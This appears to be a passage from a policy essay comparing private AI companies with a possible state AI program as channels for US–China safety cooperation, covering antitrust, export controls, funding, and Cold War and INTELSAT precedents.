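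Competition law has caused the most public argument. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, 2026. Amodei has written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one.

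Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. Four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The alleged victims are people who pay for the companies' products (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

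AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also dismissed it as a ruse. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff had proposed a much narrower exemption for AI developers that share information about threats, according to Mills. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) showed continuing debate over whether safety cooperation fits within existing law.

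An agreement to slow AI development is much harder to defend under antitrust law than an exchange of safety methods. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. For example, a 1984 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition, and it shields partners from triple damages if they notify the government. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. OpenAI and Alibaba could probably compare ways of testing a model's hacking skills without breaking antitrust law, as long as they didn't discuss prices or release dates.

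If the government merged the American developers into one federal project, the project would have no domestic competitors to conspire with, and antitrust law might not apply to it at all. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the Postal Service because the service was part of the federal government.

### Export controls and quarrels with Chinese companies

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. An engineer who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague may need a license even if they talk in California. But the rules exempt published information and usually also exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish. An American company's engineer can therefore discuss a published safety paper with someone from DeepSeek, but generally cannot explain unpublished details of how to make an advanced AI chip.

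Unpublished methods for training a model or making it safer fall somewhere between these. Most are not covered by a specific export control. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and no general replacement appears to be in force.

Whether an American company needs a license for an exchange can depend more on the partner than on the subject. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, and American companies need a license to send them almost any unpublished technology. China's nuclear weapons academy has been on the list since 1997. In early 2025 the department added Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute. The department exempts some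 work on technical standards, an exception it introduced after American engineers began to avoid meetings that Huawei attended. Shared definitions of AI incidents might qualify for this exception.

Company policies add further limits. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. These bans apply to customers, so they do not stop engineers from meeting. Disputes over copying probably do more to discourage contact. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax a year later. Engineers who believe a competitor has copied their model have an obvious reason not to explain the model's safeguards to that competitor.

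Still, the weapons laboratories had worse grievances. Soviet spies stole the design of the first plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, yet Los Alamos later invited scientists from Sarov to visit. By then, nearly half a century had passed and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

Press reports in 2025 said that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States. A private developer in China may need almost as much permission to meet Americans as a state institute does.

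| Obstacle for American firms | Status in late 2026 | Would a state program avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chip technology and listed organizations | In force | Mostly, because the government can authorize its own exchanges |
| License to export model weights | Announced in 2025, but the government declined to enforce it | Mostly, if the government revived it |
| Antitrust law | In force; Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption | Probably, if there were only one project |
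| Trade secrecy | In force, but a company can waive its own rights | Only if the government owned the methods |
| Duties to investors | In force, with wide discretion for directors | Yes |
| Bans on Chinese customers | Company policy | They would not apply |
| Disputes over copying | Unresolved | Probably not; accusations of spying would replace them |

American law allows a company to hold a basic safety exchange with many Chinese developers. It requires a license for some partners and subjects, and is unclear enough about others that a cautious company lawyer might advise against a meeting. The government could clarify the rules without taking over the company.

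### Staff, money and matching institutions

Personal contacts take years to build, which favors institutions that keep their people. Il'kaev of Sarov proposed talks on warhead safety in 1992 and was still involved in other joint work in 1998. AI engineers change employers often, and a company can lose the people who ran an exchange along with what they learned about their counterparts.

A state program might struggle to hire such people. Marsh points out in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that federal salaries are low compared with what AI specialists can earn elsewhere, even under special hiring rules. Political tests and heavy management would deter others. Marsh suggests borrowing experts from universities and nonprofits or creating a reserve corps. The program could also follow Los Alamos and have a contractor employ the staff, since a contractor can pay them outside the civil service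 scale.

Government ownership of the laboratories did not guarantee steady funding. Congress let some Nunn–Lugar funding authority lapse in the 1990s and refused new money for nuclear security in Russia in 2014. Private funding can last longer. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that two foundations, rather than either government, have paid for the AI dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The dialogue has held twelve rounds and continued through two changes of American president. US–China climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on the two countries' leaders and shrank sharply when Trump withdrew support in his first term.

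That essay, a runner-up for a student-style prize, predates the September summit, so its claim that official cooperation on AI had broken down is out of date. Its point about funding still seems sound. It also acknowledges the main weakness of the private channels, which is that their research rarely reaches policymakers.

Los Alamos and Sarov both designed nuclear weapons, so their staff could easily understand each other's problems. American and Chinese AI companies also do similar work. If the United States created a state program and China did not, the American program's engineers would lose their closest counterparts and have to deal with a mixture of Chinese companies, ministries and state-backed institutes. Forethought raises the possibility that China would respond by centralizing its own development. The two countries would then have similar programs, but their rivalry might be worse.

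One advantage of contact between two state programs is that everyone would know the participants represented governments. China Focus notes that Western researchers sometimes cannot tell whether a colleague at a Chinese institute is giving a personal opinion or the government's.

### Surviving an accusation

The Cox inquiry allows a rare comparison between private companies and state laboratories, because it accused both at about the same time. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed just after takeoff, destroying an American satellite built by Space Systems/Loral. Engineers from Loral, Hughes and other companies then reviewed the Chinese investigation of the failure, and Loral sent their report to China without a license. The Cox committee concluded that the advice could help China build more reliable missiles.

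Loral settled with the government in 2002 for $20 million. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million the following year over this launch and earlier ones. Congress had put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and American satellites soon stopped flying on Chinese rockets.

The companies therefore lost money and a way of reaching orbit, while the laboratories lost contact with their Chinese counterparts for years. The satellite case is an uncomfortable precedent for AI because the engineers were working on reliability, which is close to safety. Advice that makes a rocket more reliable for launching satellites can also make it more reliable for delivering warheads. A license would have protected the companies from prosecution, but the laboratories had government approval and still lost their program.

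If a single state program held the only channel, one scandal could end contact. In a private industry, an accusation against one company does not have to stop the others from talking, unless Congress changes the rules for all of them, as it did for satellites.

### The case against state programs

The most serious objection is that a government would classify much of what firms can now discuss. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that the secrecy of a military program would prevent the open research and wide collaboration needed to solve hard technical problems. Companies' researchers already publish papers and attend conferences abroad, whereas a physicist at Los Alamos could not answer a letter from Sarov in 1989. In May 2024, at a summit organized by the British and South Korean governments, Zhipu signed the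 same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Officials would also control every contact a state AI program made, as they did in the exchange with Chinese weapons scientists. Congress could restrict contact further by attaching conditions to the program's funding. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies without special permission, and one sentence in a budget law could place the same limit on a state AI program. Congress could restrict private companies too, but it would need to write a broader law and face their lobbyists.

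Another danger is that China would see an American national project as a bid for dominance. AI Frontiers argues that if superintelligence promised a decisive military advantage, Chinese leaders would have reason to treat the project as a threat to their country's existence. They might attack the project's data centers rather than accept permanent inferiority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, similarly expects rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate through AI, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

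This reasoning depends more on what a project might achieve than on who owns it. If Chinese leaders expected OpenAI to give the United States a decisive advantage, they would have the same reason to attack OpenAI's computers. State ownership might make the threat look more deliberate, especially if the government announced the project as part of a race.

Forethought is less certain about the effect on China. A merged Western project could pool its computing power and gain a longer lead, which might later allow it to slow down for safety. But China might respond by speeding up, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, and relations with China are only part of that judgment.

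Marsh considers a race with heavy government involvement better than a race among companies with little oversight, but much worse than a verified agreement with China. Marsh therefore recommends more official and semi-official talks with Beijing, regardless of who builds the models.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize. Her design for a government project includes a geopolitics division that would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as the theft of model weights or a threat of military action. The project's leaders would also keep the option of giving up the race if they learned they could not build AGI safely. These are useful preparations for diplomacy, but they would not have the project's engineers meet Chinese engineers. She leaves joint technical work to the verification team outside the secret core, so she in effect accepts part of the objection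 about secrecy.

### What defenders of a state program could answer

Governments can choose to declassify an entire field of research. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified most of their research on controlled fusion. In 1969 scientists from a British government laboratory took their own equipment to Moscow and confirmed the temperatures that Soviet scientists had reported for their fusion machine. A state AI program could similarly publish its work on verification while keeping its training methods secret. Companies also keep secrets, and their engineers cannot freely discuss an unpublished model with a competitor.

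A government project also need not be military. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that a secret project could set off a militarized race and propose an open, civilian program like Apollo. Their plan includes diplomacy with China to avoid escalation. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American economic output a year at their height, but they differed in purpose and openness.

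US–Soviet cooperation in space partly supports Chessen and Martell's argument. In 1972 the two countries agreed to dock a spacecraft from each, and their engineers designed a compatible docking system. An Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz in orbit in July 1975. The two countries had competed fiercely in space, but NASA was a civilian agency whose work was largely public, and the docking mechanism revealed little about missiles. Chessen and Martell want their AI program to serve national defense as well as civilian needs, so its engineers would have more to keep secret.

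Official control also has benefits. The weapons scientists knew what they could discuss, and their governments could act on what they learned. Most contact between American and Chinese AI researchers today involves published work. This contact has not given either government access to the logs of a failed model or a reliable way to check a data center.

These answers work much better for an open, civilian program than for a classified one. The state programs that Congress's China commission and others have imagined would probably be closer to classified programs.

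### Company engineers with government authority

The government could gain some of the advantages of a state program without creating one. It could license named engineers from several companies to discuss agreed subjects with Chinese counterparts, with an official in the room. Commercial space launches are also a precedent for this. From 1990, American companies sent satellites to China for launch under an agreement between the two governments that limited what Chinese engineers could see, and Defense Department monitors attended many of the launches.

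An AI license could copy the warhead exchange's separate category for sensitive information. The narrow antitrust exemption in the Banks–Schiff proposal could cover American companies that share threat information with each other. Companies could still refuse to take part, and the license would not protect the exchange if Congress turned against the exchange.

Government evaluators, such as the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are another possible channel, and they would not need to own or sell a model. But companies give the center access to their models voluntarily, and they might share less if they thought the information could reach Beijing. A law that placed evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would reduce that problem.

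Sandia National Laboratories proposes that the American national laboratories host technical Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues. It counts at least eight such American–Chinese dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of them specifically about frontier AI safety. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and the proposal would bring in more engineers and company representatives. Sandia thinks the company representatives would spot practical problems and help keep new rules from holding back American companies.

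The laboratories have cleared staff, AI specialists and long experience working with governments and scientists. Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center has worked on verification and other confidence-building measures since 1994, including with Russian scientists. The proposal presents the center as a neutral third party. That description is hard to accept in talks with China, since Sandia helps design American nuclear weapons and is proposing a role for itself. The center would more realistically be an American host with unusual technical experience.

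A provision of the 2025 defense act generally bars Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories without a waiver, so the laboratories could instead send their engineers to meetings at a university or in a third country. Yang Fujia's advice to keep scientific and official visits separate also supports meeting away from the laboratories, though the Chinese weapons academy later expected officials to take part. Participants could identify a joint verification experiment, but governments and companies would still have to approve it.

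### INTELSAT

The satellite network INTELSAT shows how governments and private companies can divide this work more permanently. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with some directors chosen by the president, to build a communications satellite system. Two years later the United States and its partners set up INTELSAT through two linked agreements. Governments signed one, which set out the principles. Each government's chosen telecommunications company or agency signed the other, which covered money and operations.

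Comsat managed the system at first and held about 60% of the votes, but major decisions also needed the support of partners holding at least another 12.5%. European governments disliked Comsat's dominance. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced its share and gradually ended its control of management.

American and British specialists taught other countries' engineers to build and run the ground stations but kept much tighter control of the rockets, which resembled missiles. The early seminars were mostly lectures, which frustrated engineers who had questions about their own stations. As the equipment became more complicated, the training had to become more interactive. This fits Ding's argument about tacit knowledge, though here the teachers had little reason to fear questions.

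INTELSAT's division of labor could suit AI incident reports and technical standards. Governments would agree on what to share and protect, and each would appoint companies or institutes to do the technical work. This arrangement would be much harder to copy for frontier models, because INTELSAT began mainly among American allies, and the United States had a long lead in a service that the others wanted to buy. A ground station was also much less useful to a military rival than an advanced training method would be.

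The Soviet Union did not join the INTELSAT satellite network until 1991, and it helped set up a competing network before then. But in 1971 it agreed with the United States to send one circuit of the Washington–Moscow hotline over INTELSAT satellites and another over Soviet ones, so it built a ground station that could use INTELSAT. The satellite hotline opened in 1978. Governments controlled the messages, and a network partly run by private companies helped carry them. An AI incident channel would require more from companies, because they would also have to supply the information.
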